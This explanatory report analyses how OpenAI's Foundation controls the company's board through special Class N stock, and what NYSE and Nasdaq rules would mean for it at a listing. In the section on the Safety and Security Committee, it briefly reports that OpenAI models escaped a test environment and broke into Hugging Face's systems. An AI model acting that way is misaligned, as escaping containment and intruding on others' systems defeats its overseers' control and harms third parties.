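# Stock exchange rules and index eligibility for companies controlled through special rights

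## How someone who owns little of a listed company can control it

A listed company is one whose shares the public can buy and sell on a stock exchange. Whoever owns most of the shares usually controls the company, but the law also allows arrangements in which a founder with a tenth of the stock can outvote everyone else, or a foundation with one special share can choose the whole board. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, chooses the company's board through special stock of this kind. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

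### What a share's vote does

A share gives its owner part of the company's profits and usually a vote, but no say in daily business. OpenAI Group, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a company's affairs under the direction of its board. The board hires the chief executive and can fire them, so anyone who can choose the directors can indirectly run the company.

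The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly election of directors, normally at an annual meeting. Few shareholders attend in person. Most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes as they direct (*Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC). Shareholders also vote on other matters, such as a merger, a proposal from a fellow shareholder, or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets the rights of each kind of share. Here, "ordinary resolution" means a vote on any of these other matters.

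Unless a Delaware company chooses otherwise, an ordinary resolution generally needs a majority of the shares present at the meeting, while directors need only a plurality. Under plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win, however few votes they receive, so an unopposed candidate needs only one. Shareholders who dislike that candidate can "withhold" their votes. The SEC notes that this may influence the board's later choice of nominees, but it cannot keep the candidate off the board.

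Most of the largest companies have switched to a majority standard for electing directors, but many smaller ones have not. Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026), in *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority Support*, counted 1,882 American companies that still use plurality voting in uncontested elections, nearly half of those they covered. Shareholders voted on 22,635 board nominees in the first half of 2025. Of these, 72 failed to win majority support, and seven of the 72 left. Voting no is therefore a weak way to remove a director, even where every share has a vote. Shareholders have a better chance if they run a rival candidate or gather a majority of all the votes to remove the director, which the Delaware Code usually allows without a stated reason.

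The default rule is "one share, one vote". Unlike in political elections, votes belong to shares rather than people, so someone with a thousand shares has a thousand votes, according to an online law textbook on Open Casebook. The phrase is also the slogan of investors who think every company should work this way. Under the Delaware Code, the rule applies "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation", which is the formal name of the charter. A company that wants unequal votes only has to write them into its charter.

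### Three ways to separate control from ownership

The commonest method is to give some shares extra votes. A company with two kinds of share that carry different votes is a dual-class company, and multi-class is the general term. Ten votes a share is a typical figure for the favoured class. At that rate a holder needs just over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, to outvote everyone else together. (If the holder owns a fraction x of the shares, the holder wins when 10x is greater than 1 − x.)

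The dating-app company Bumble ties the extra votes to the owner. Shares held by its founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, or by the investment firm Blackstone have ten votes each, and all other shares have one. A shareholder sued, arguing that Delaware law does not permit votes that depend on who holds the share, but Vice Chancellor Laster of the state's Court of Chancery upheld the arrangement.

A company can go further and sell non-voting shares to the public, with the same claim on profits as the insiders' shares. The insiders can then sell as much of the company as they like without losing any votes, provided they keep the few shares that carry them.

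A special appointment right is a power to elect or remove directors that belongs to a particular share or holder, regardless of how much of the company that holder owns. It changes only who fills the board, not how votes on ordinary resolutions are counted. The Delaware Code lets a charter give any class of stock, even one consisting of a single share, the right to elect one or more directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause.

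In a hypothetical company with 100 shares and seven board seats, a founder owns 10 shares and the public owns 90. Every shareholder votes, and the public always votes against the founder.

| How the company assigns votes | Founder's votes on an ordinary resolution | Founder's votes in a board election |
|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 10 of 100: loses | 10 of 100: wins no seats |
| Founder's shares have ten votes each | 100 of 190: wins | 100 of 190: wins all seven seats |
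| Public's shares have no votes | 10 of 10: wins | 10 of 10: wins all seven seats |
| One of the founder's shares alone elects the board | 10 of 100: loses | 1 of 1: wins all seven seats |

The two columns disagree only in the last row. The founder with the special share picks every director but can be outvoted 90 to 10 on any ordinary resolution. The founder therefore has either 100% or 10% of the votes, depending on which vote one counts, and the people who write exchange and index rules have to choose one. Under a rule about how much voting power the public holds, the figure for this company could be 90% or zero.

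The special share also protects control better than extra votes do when a company raises money. Suppose the company sells the public another 100 shares on the same terms as before. The founder with ten-vote shares now has 100 of 290 votes, about 34%, and has lost control, while the founder with the special share owns 5% of the company and still fills all seven board seats.

The public can use its 90 votes in that last company to block a merger or charter change that the board wants, but it cannot start one, because in Delaware both begin with a board resolution and the founder chose the board. The founder's control is therefore fairly safe as long as the directors stay loyal to the founder.

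Directors do not always go along with the shareholder who can elect most of them. Insituform of North America, a pipe-repair business, had sold about 7.9 million Class A shares to the public, while about a million Class B shares went to a company owned by the three men behind the repair process. The two classes had the same voting rights except in board elections, where the B shares elected two-thirds of the directors. In 1987, after a fraud dispute among the owners, an English court put receivers in charge of just over half of the B shares, and the sitting directors could no longer be sure how those shares would vote. The directors postponed the annual meeting and issued 51,000 new B shares to their own chairman, which pushed the receivers slightly below half of the class. They then proposed a merger that would have turned every B share into common stock without special rights, and put it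 to a shareholder vote in which the A shares outnumbered the B shares by more than seven to one.

The receivers argued in court that the directors were only entrenching themselves. Chancellor William Allen blocked the merger in August. Two months later, in *Insituform of North America v. Chandler* (Allen, 1987), he also upheld the removal of four directors by holders of 674,375 B shares, who had acted without the A shareholders. The court therefore enforced the special right, but the company's own board had threatened it through an ordinary vote in which the special class counted for little. How durable such a right is depends partly on what else in the charter protects it against such a vote.

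### The outsiders who can object

To list its shares in the United States, a company usually needs to be admitted by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq. An exchange can refuse a company or attach conditions, such as a minimum number of directors who are independent of management. For some 60 years, the NYSE required every listed company to give its common shareholders equal votes. That ended in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Reluctant Exchanges Back End to 1 Share, 1 Vote Rule* reported that the heads of the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange told the SEC they still believed in the principle, but that competition between exchanges might force them to give it up. An exchange that turns a company away may lose it to a rival, which limits how much it can demand. Today both the NYSE and Nasdaq list multi-class companies, and both relax some of their board rules for a "controlled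 company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

Index providers, such as S&P Dow Jones Indices, FTSE Russell and MSCI, decide which shares belong to a stock index like the S&P 500. They have no power over a company's listing, and they own no stake and cast no votes in the company. But they can exclude its shares from an index, and the funds that track the index then do not put money into them.

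An index fund buys whatever its index contains, so only the index provider can exclude a company because of how its board is chosen. The SEC tells investors that their two main ways to express an opinion about a company are voting and selling. An index fund cannot sell while the company stays in the index. Its vote may count for very little if the company is multi-class, and it has no vote on directors if a special share elects the whole board.

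Other institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and asset managers, have more choice. Where they pick their own shares, they can decline to buy at the listing or insist on a lower price. Their objections probably carry the most weight then, because the company wants their cash. Afterwards they can sell, vote against the board's proposals, or oppose directors if they have a vote on them. The biggest asset managers also run index funds, so they may hold a company through one fund that they would have avoided in another.

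Many of these investors own shares in thousands of companies and pay a governance adviser, also called a proxy adviser, to recommend how to vote. The two main firms are ISS and Glass Lewis, where Rourke, Wenger and Wendt work. Advisers count unequal voting rights against a board, and some shareholders vote accordingly. Rourke and colleagues list multi-class structures among the five most common reasons why directors failed to win majority support in 2025, at 11%. But advisers can influence only their clients' votes, so if public shareholders elect none of the directors, a recommendation against a director cannot affect the result.

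### OpenAI's plan to list

In October 2025 OpenAI finished a reorganisation that made its business OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. After the reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, through special stock known as Class N.

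In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. It left the timing open, saying "it may be a while" (OpenAI, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December the expected date had narrowed to the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

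People disagree about whether the Foundation's power to choose the board would last once outside shareholders and their advisers could challenge it. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents nonprofit control as a settled feature of the company. But in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) see a built-in conflict in raising money from profit-seeking investors and then letting self-appointed guardians overrule them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls on the SEC to pause the listing, or set conditions on it, until OpenAI has disclosed the risks.

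## What OpenAI's charter gives its Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 the two offices allowed the reorganisation on conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out Delaware's conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a longer memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which reproduces parts of the new company's charter.

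OpenAI filed the charter in Delaware on 28 October 2025. It is 30 pages long and allows the company to issue 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one extra share in the common stock total would be consistent with a single Class N share, although the memorandum doesn't give the number of Class N shares.

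### Electing and removing directors

For as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but both attorneys general left out the word "sole" when describing that power. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan, this is because the charter's fifth article also lets the company's shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. But the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

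Holders of the ordinary classes of stock, Class A and Class B, therefore cannot vote to elect directors but can vote to remove them. Not For Private Gain gives the two-thirds threshold for shareholders as a whole, without separate figures for the two classes. This removal right goes beyond Delaware's default, under which only the Class N holder could remove directors without cause. Once OpenAI lists, the public would have no votes in a board election but could have well over half the votes on removing a director.

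One clause in the memorandum seems to imply that Class B stock could sometimes vote in director elections. The company needs the Foundation's consent to create stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", with an exception for some Class B stock that would be pointless if Class B could never vote on directors. The exception may concern the vote to remove directors, because Delaware law ordinarily gives that vote to stock that can vote in board elections. Or Class B may gain a vote in elections if the Foundation ever gives up its Class N stock. Under either reading, Class B has no vote in elections today, and both attorneys general describe the power to appoint directors as the Foundation's alone.

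Shareholders who removed a director could not choose the replacement. On the present board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could replace them with three others who hold the same views. Not For Private Gain still counts the shareholders' removal power as a weakness, because they could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission.

### Why the 26% stake matters little

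The right to appoint the board depends only on holding Class N stock. The memorandum sets no minimum for the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell all of them and still choose all the directors.

The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen already. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion in June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which would be about 23% of that. Selling new shares in a listing would lower the percentage further. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares, but only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

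The Foundation's ordinary shares do help it protect a director whom others want to remove. Suppose every share has one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all votes. If the Foundation owns a fraction f of the shares, the other holders must cast at least 2/3 ÷ (1 − f) of their own votes for removal to succeed without it.

| Foundation's share of the stock | Directors it appoints | Share of all other stock needed to remove a director against its wishes |
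|---|---|---|
| 26% | All | 90% |
| 20% | All | 83% |
| 10% | All | 74% |
| 0% | All | 67% |

Based on the October 2025 figures, nobody could remove a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's votes. A listing would spread the shares among many more holders. Gathering 74% or 83% of those shares for one vote would be very hard, since American shareholders seldom reach even a simple majority against a director. It would be easier if the charter counts only the votes cast. The Foundation can remove a director without other shareholders' support, by a resolution of its own board.

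### The acts that need the Foundation's consent

A right to choose directors is worth little if those directors can cancel it, as Insituform's tried to do. The California Attorney General's memorandum therefore lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the board's working rules.
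2. Amend the part of the charter that contains the mission.
3. Sell the company or its material assets. The charter's term for a sale of the company is a "Deemed Liquidation Event". In start-ups' charters this usually covers a merger or sale that passes control to new owners, and usually leaves out a stock market listing.
4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create any other stock that can vote on the election of directors, or give that vote to existing stock. The company can still authorise more Class B stock, or issue it to pay for an acquisition, without asking.
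6. Change the charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

Insituform's directors tried to issue new special shares and to abolish the class through a merger. At OpenAI, either move would need the Foundation's approval.

The list has gaps. The Class B exception lets the company dilute the Foundation's ordinary shares, which weakens the Foundation's ability to block a removal. The protection against charter changes covers only those that hurt the Class N holder more than other shareholders, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a change that hurts everyone. The six items also leave out most of what a company does. OpenAI Group can sign a contract, set prices, lobby a government or borrow money without the Foundation's consent, provided it sells no material assets. On most such questions, its directors must weigh the mission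 against shareholders' financial interests. If the Foundation dislikes the result, its remedy is to replace the directors.

### Who can change the arrangement

Changing the Class N rights would require OpenAI Group's board to propose an amendment, the Foundation to approve it in writing and, under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the voting stock to agree. Outside shareholders can therefore block an amendment, but they cannot pass one on their own, however many shares they hold. The Foundation can also give up the stock. In the memorandum, OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that this decision would be made, "if ever", by the Foundation's board.

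The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the Class N rights in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

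This list doesn't include surrendering the Class N stock, though that would presumably count as a change of control. Delaware's press release uses a looser phrase, "significant changes in corporate governance". According to Not For Private Gain's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the two states' conditions, the Delaware condition is the same as California's except that it omits the headquarters.

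The notice counts as filed only if it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. An attorney general who opposed a change would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it within the three weeks or go to court, most likely arguing that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. Jennings has said publicly that her office is "not shy" about suing. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone.

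The right is therefore most likely to be lost through a decision by the Foundation's board. Investors who wanted to remove it would have to persuade a majority of the board, and the attorneys general would have to decide whether to contest the removal.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

According to OpenAI's announcements up to September 2026, the Foundation's board has eleven members and OpenAI Group's has nine. All nine Group directors also sit on the Foundation's board: Bret Taylor (chair of both boards), Sam Altman (chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined in July 2026. The Foundation said then that their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses.

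Only two of the Foundation's directors do not also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on AI alignment until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

Delaware and California had both required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation, and Christiano was appointed shortly before that deadline. According to Delaware's press release, the Foundation only needs to have two such directors, which it now does. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP is the nonprofit), and Christiano was not on the board when OpenAI signed it. On a strict reading, one of the directors of October 2025 should have left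 the company's board instead. The difference is small, but appointing a newcomer does not reduce the number of directors who sit on both boards.

In any vote to weaken the Class N rights, nine of the eleven Foundation directors would also be directors of the company seeking the change. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, could not block it by themselves. The nine owe the Foundation loyalty to its mission, and the memorandum requires them to take yearly training on the duties of each seat. The group Not For Private Gain, however, argues that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if people with two seats put the company first. It would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by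 its co-founder Elon Musk.

OpenAI also promised California that most of the company's directors would be independent, and that only independent directors would sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. The company's board itself decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain objects that Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

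### The committee that can halt a release

The California Attorney General's memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The committee's powers over the company do not come from the Class N stock. It can demand precautions, up to stopping a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

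The committee has used this power. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held models up on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, welcomes it but notes that the public still does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

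It is less clear how far the power reaches, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and it has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. In July 2026 it disclosed that a group of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The trouble had begun two months earlier with models still in training, so a veto over releases would have come too late. To intervene in time, the committee would have had to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain also found no evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

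For a future shareholder, this contract may matter more than the right to choose the board. Replacing directors is drastic, and the Foundation has little reason to do it while the same people sit on both boards. The committee has already held back a finished product, which costs the company revenue immediately. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not list the contract among the six matters that need consent under the Class N stock.

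### What a listing would trigger

The memorandum does not mention a listing. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's rights, cause them to expire on a later date or event (a sunset), or require the Foundation to give the 21 days' notice.

The steps that go with a listing might require the Foundation's approval or notice to the attorneys general. When a company lists, its private investors' preferred stock usually converts into common stock, and the company usually adopts a new charter. If OpenAI's new charter weakened the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to approve it and the attorneys general would have to be told first. The Foundation would also have to approve if OpenAI sold the public a new kind of stock with a vote on the election of directors. But OpenAI could probably sell stock to the public without special notice to the attorneys general if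 the stock lacked that vote and the Class N rights stayed the same. The sale would still be unlikely to surprise them, since senior executives have to be available to meet California's office every quarter.

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not amended the charter between the reorganisation and September 2026, and asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

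OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". A judge had removed one obstacle to listing in May by dismissing Musk's suit to undo the conversion to a for-profit business, after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). A month later, however, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The latest reports still point to a listing in the first half of 2027. The draft filing is still confidential, and OpenAI has not published the charter under which it would list.

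## What the NYSE and Nasdaq allow controlled companies to do

The Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's board would not disqualify the company from listing on the NYSE or Nasdaq. But both exchanges regulate who sits on a company's board and committees, with exemptions for controlled companies, and limit how a company can change its shareholders' voting rights after it lists. The limits on changing voting rights probably matter more to the Foundation, because they would make it very hard to regain a right it gave up after the listing.

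### What a controlled company can skip

The NYSE defines a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds "more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors". Nasdaq's Rule 5615(c) has the same test. Shareholders can qualify together as a group, and their total can include shares covered by an agreement on how to vote in board elections, according to *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018), a survey by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

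Most listed companies must have a board with a majority of independent directors, a fully independent committee that sets executives' pay, and another that nominates directors. Controlled companies are exempt from all three requirements. Nasdaq says in an interpretive note that majority shareholders' ownership gives them the right to select directors and control decisions such as executive pay.

A controlled company can use all, some or none of the exemptions. According to Morrison Foerster's survey, a company claims controlled status in its first listing application. If it relies on an exemption, SEC disclosure rules require it to name the exemption and explain why it qualifies.

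"Independent" here means independent of management. The board must decide that a director has no material relationship with the company, but the NYSE also sets tests that the board cannot waive. A director fails if, in the past three years, the company has employed them or has paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months, not counting directors' fees. Someone who works for a customer or supplier fails if its dealings with the company in any of the past three years exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of the customer's or supplier's revenue. Owning a lot of stock does not by itself disqualify a director.

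A company that loses its controlled status has up to a year to meet the full requirements. The NYSE gives newly listed companies a similar timetable.

| NYSE requirement | Deadline after a first listing | Deadline after control ends |
|---|---|---|
| One independent member on each of the pay and nominating committees | When the share sale closes or five business days after listing, whichever is earlier | The day control ends |
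| A majority of independent members on each | 90 days | 90 days |
| Only independent members on each | One year | One year |
| A majority of independent directors on the board | One year | One year |
| Only independent members on the audit committee | One year after the SEC registration takes effect | No extra time, because controlled companies are never exempt |

These rules have changed little recently. As of January 2026, the NYSE had last amended the section containing the definition and the timetable in June 2023. An SEC notice (2024) describes a proposal to revise Nasdaq's timetable for new companies. Some companies had complained that the requirement to have an independent member on each committee at the moment of listing interfered with the usual board meeting to appoint more directors.

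### What it cannot skip

Every controlled company still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts and outside auditor. Exchanges cannot waive this requirement because it comes from a federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. SEC Rule 10A-3 requires exchanges to refuse or remove a company that does not comply (eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*).

The NYSE requires an audit committee to have at least three members. All must understand financial statements, or learn to within a reasonable time, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. Rule 10A-3 also bars members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company and from being an "affiliated person" of it, which broadly means someone who controls the company or belongs to an organisation that does.

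Despite that ban, OpenAI's outside directors could serve on the audit committee without leaving the board of the Foundation, which controls the company. All nine of OpenAI's directors sit on both boards, but Rule 10A-3 exempts anyone who sits on the boards of a listed company and its affiliate, provided they are otherwise independent of both and receive only ordinary directors' pay. An executive or employee of an affiliate automatically counts as affiliated, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. A separate safe harbour covers people who are not executives of the listed company and own no more than 10% of any class of its voting stock, directly or indirectly. The Foundation owns all the Class N stock, so lawyers could argue over whether its directors indirectly own it too.

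The rule is meant to keep the auditors independent of management. It does not give public shareholders a representative on the committee, and at OpenAI the Foundation would have appointed every member.

Controlled companies must also comply with the rest of the NYSE's governance section, including its requirements for an internal audit function, a code of conduct, published governance guidelines and a shareholder vote on new share-based pay plans. The vote on pay plans could give OpenAI's public shareholders some leverage, because AI companies compete for staff partly with stock and a defeat would make it harder for OpenAI to compete for them. The Foundation's right to appoint directors would not decide the vote, so the Foundation could lose it unless the listing charter gave Class N extra votes on other matters.

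### Whether OpenAI would qualify

The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, but it holds all the stock that can vote in board elections. It therefore has 100% of "the voting power for the election of directors" under the plain wording of the definition, regardless of the size of its economic stake. Its nonprofit status should not matter either, since it is also a corporation and the definition's "another company" is not limited to businesses.

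An exchange could reject this reading if the listing charter let the Foundation name directors by written notice, without an election, because the exchange could treat that power as something other than voting power. The two attorneys general describe it as a power to "appoint" directors. The NYSE's manual covers companies that must let third parties nominate directors in its rules for companies that need a nominating committee, so a company can evidently be subject to a special appointment right without being a controlled company. But the manual's examples, such as preferred shareholders who can elect directors after the company misses a dividend, usually involve a few seats and not the whole board.

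Nasdaq's explanation of the exemption also fits the Foundation badly. It refers to majority shareholders and their ownership rights, but the Foundation is a minority shareholder by value. Other shareholders can also remove some of OpenAI's directors by a two-thirds vote. Someone who thinks the exemption should require holding most of the money at stake, or having complete control of the board, could use either fact to argue that OpenAI should not have it.

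But the wording of the rule makes these arguments harder to sustain. The test is who can elect directors, not who can remove them, and shareholders who removed an OpenAI director would have no say in the replacement. The narrower reading also has an odd result. If the Class N stock doesn't count, nobody has any voting power for the election of OpenAI's directors, because the ordinary shares have none, and so there is no total against which to measure the 50% threshold.

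Neither exchange's definition of a controlled company mentions special appointment rights. The nearest guidance is in rulings the NYSE has published under its separate rule on voting rights. In a 1996 ruling, an investor was to receive preferred stock that elected four of a company's seven directors, in return for providing between 32% and 64% of its equity capital. The exchange described the investor as having control of the board at either figure. This shows that the NYSE has considered the number of directors a class of stock can elect as well as the capital invested, although the ruling does not settle who counts as a controlled company.

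OpenAI would therefore very probably qualify if it applied. It is less clear whether a company such as Anthropic would qualify, where a special share elects only a majority of the directors, because the exchange would have to decide how to add up votes that different holders cast for different seats.

### Why OpenAI may not need the exemptions

OpenAI has already promised California that a majority of its directors will be independent and that only independent directors will sit on its pay and nominations committees. These are most of the requirements the exemptions would let it avoid. If it used the exemptions to drop either commitment, it would break its agreement with the attorney general. It would also have to tell investors that it was relying on the exemption while asking them to buy shares that carry no vote in electing directors.

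The Foundation doesn't need the nominating exemption to keep its power either. If a company is "legally required by contract or otherwise" to let a third party nominate directors, the NYSE does not require those nominations to go through the nominating committee. OpenAI could therefore comply with the ordinary rule by having a fully independent committee and still let the Foundation choose all nine directors. The committee could advise the Foundation, draft the governance guidelines and oversee the board's yearly evaluation.

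OpenAI might claim the exemptions because its own idea of an independent director may be looser than the NYSE's. But the exchange's customer test would probably not exclude David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors whose banks are OpenAI customers. For a bank with $10 billion in annual revenue, the limit is $200 million in payments to OpenAI. The board would still have to find that neither director had a material relationship with OpenAI, considering the banks' dealings as well as the directors' own.

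Even if both men failed the independence test, six of OpenAI's nine directors would be independent, provided the others passed, and a majority is five. Sam Altman cannot count as independent because he is the chief executive. The committee requirement is stricter, because a single member who fails the test puts the whole committee in breach. By claiming controlled status, OpenAI could avoid such a breach if a pay committee member's employer became too large a customer. That benefit is modest, and replacing the member would be simpler.

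If OpenAI declined the exemptions, the Foundation would still choose the whole board. Following the ordinary independence rules would show investors that most directors had no close ties to management, but not whether those directors put the Foundation's mission ahead of the share price.

### How the exchanges came to protect existing votes

The rules on shareholders' votes have a different origin. In 1984 General Motors announced that it would issue a second class of stock with half a vote per share, which broke the NYSE's one-share-one-vote rule. The exchange did not want to enforce the rule against General Motors, and two years later it asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing a company that took away or reduced the votes of its existing common shareholders, even if shareholders had approved the change.

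The Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives, challenged the rule in court. The SEC argued that Congress had wanted shareholders to have fair voting rights when it gave the agency power over proxy votes. It also argued that shareholders could vote against their own interests, since small investors have little reason to study a proposal when their votes are unlikely to change the outcome. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in June 1990. Judge Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, did not dispute the SEC's worry about small investors. But the court held that Congress had given the agency power over how companies inform shareholders and run votes, not over how many votes each share has, which was for the states to regulate. It reasoned that if the SEC could dictate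 voting rights through the exchanges, it could also use them to create a federal corporate law, which Congress had never approved.

The decision still limits what the SEC could do about OpenAI. The agency can press for fuller disclosure before the company sells shares, which is the main thing the Fortune commentary calls for. The agency probably could not require that public shareholders elect some of the directors.

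The court left the exchanges free to adopt such rules themselves, subject to the SEC's approval. The NYSE had already copied Rule 19c-4 into its own rulebook in 1989, and it kept the rule after the court's decision. In 1994 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, suggested a common policy, and the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq's parent agreed to one (SEC 2008). That policy is now Section 313 of the NYSE's manual and Nasdaq's Rule 5640. Under it, a company cannot "disparately" reduce or restrict existing public shareholders' votes, by issuing stock or in any other way. This means that it cannot cut some holders' voting power relative to others'.

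The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) explains why a company can still go public with unequal votes. It has no public shareholders who could lose voting power, and new investors know about the unequal votes when they buy. The order warns that exchanges will generally refuse a company that issued stock shortly before listing in a way that would have broken the policy. This should not affect OpenAI, which created its Class N stock in October 2025, when it had no public shareholders, and would list with it as part of its original structure.

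A pension fund for Houston firefighters had asked for stricter terms, including a requirement that the class with fewer votes always elect at least a quarter of the board. OpenAI's present charter would not meet that requirement. The SEC decided that the law did not require such safeguards, again because investors in a dual-class company accept its structure when they buy shares. Each exchange may still set a stricter standard than the common policy.

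### Whether the Foundation could take back a right it gave up

The exchanges' policy forbids a listed company from issuing a new share that takes the vote on directors away from all its other shareholders. Suppose OpenAI lists, investors press for a vote on directors, and the Foundation's board gives up the Class N stock, so the ordinary shares gain that vote. Issuing the Foundation a new share with the old powers a few years later would break this policy, even if OpenAI's directors agreed to it.

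Giving an investor board seats by contract would not avoid the rule. Exchanges look closely at any agreement that lets an investor nominate or designate directors, and Nasdaq objects if the number of seats is out of proportion to the investor's stake, according to Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019). The NYSE also generally allows an investor a share of board seats roughly in line with its equity. Under that standard, a holder with 26% of OpenAI could have two of the nine seats.

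Shareholder approval might not be enough either. In 1998 the NYSE rejected a plan to make one company's high-vote stock convertible into low-vote stock, even though the company intended to ask each class of shareholders for approval. The exchange feared that public holders would convert to get the more easily traded shares, leaving a large shareholder with a larger percentage of the vote.

OpenAI could try keeping Class N in its charter after the surrender and later describe the new share as more of an existing class. Companies can usually issue more high-vote stock if they had such a class when they listed. But in 1999 the NYSE refused to let a company do this for a shareholder who had about 56% of the votes and wanted to keep a majority after some planned acquisitions. The exchange accepted that the company had a genuine business reason but found that the main purpose was to entrench the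 shareholder. It would be hard to argue that a share issued to put the Foundation back in charge had a different main purpose.

OpenAI also could not leave the exchange, restore the right and return. Under the 1994 policy, the exchanges generally refuse to relist a company that left to make a forbidden change. If one exchange delists a company for breaking the policy, the others will not list it. OpenAI would have to give up its listing permanently, or at least until an exchange was willing to overlook why it had left.

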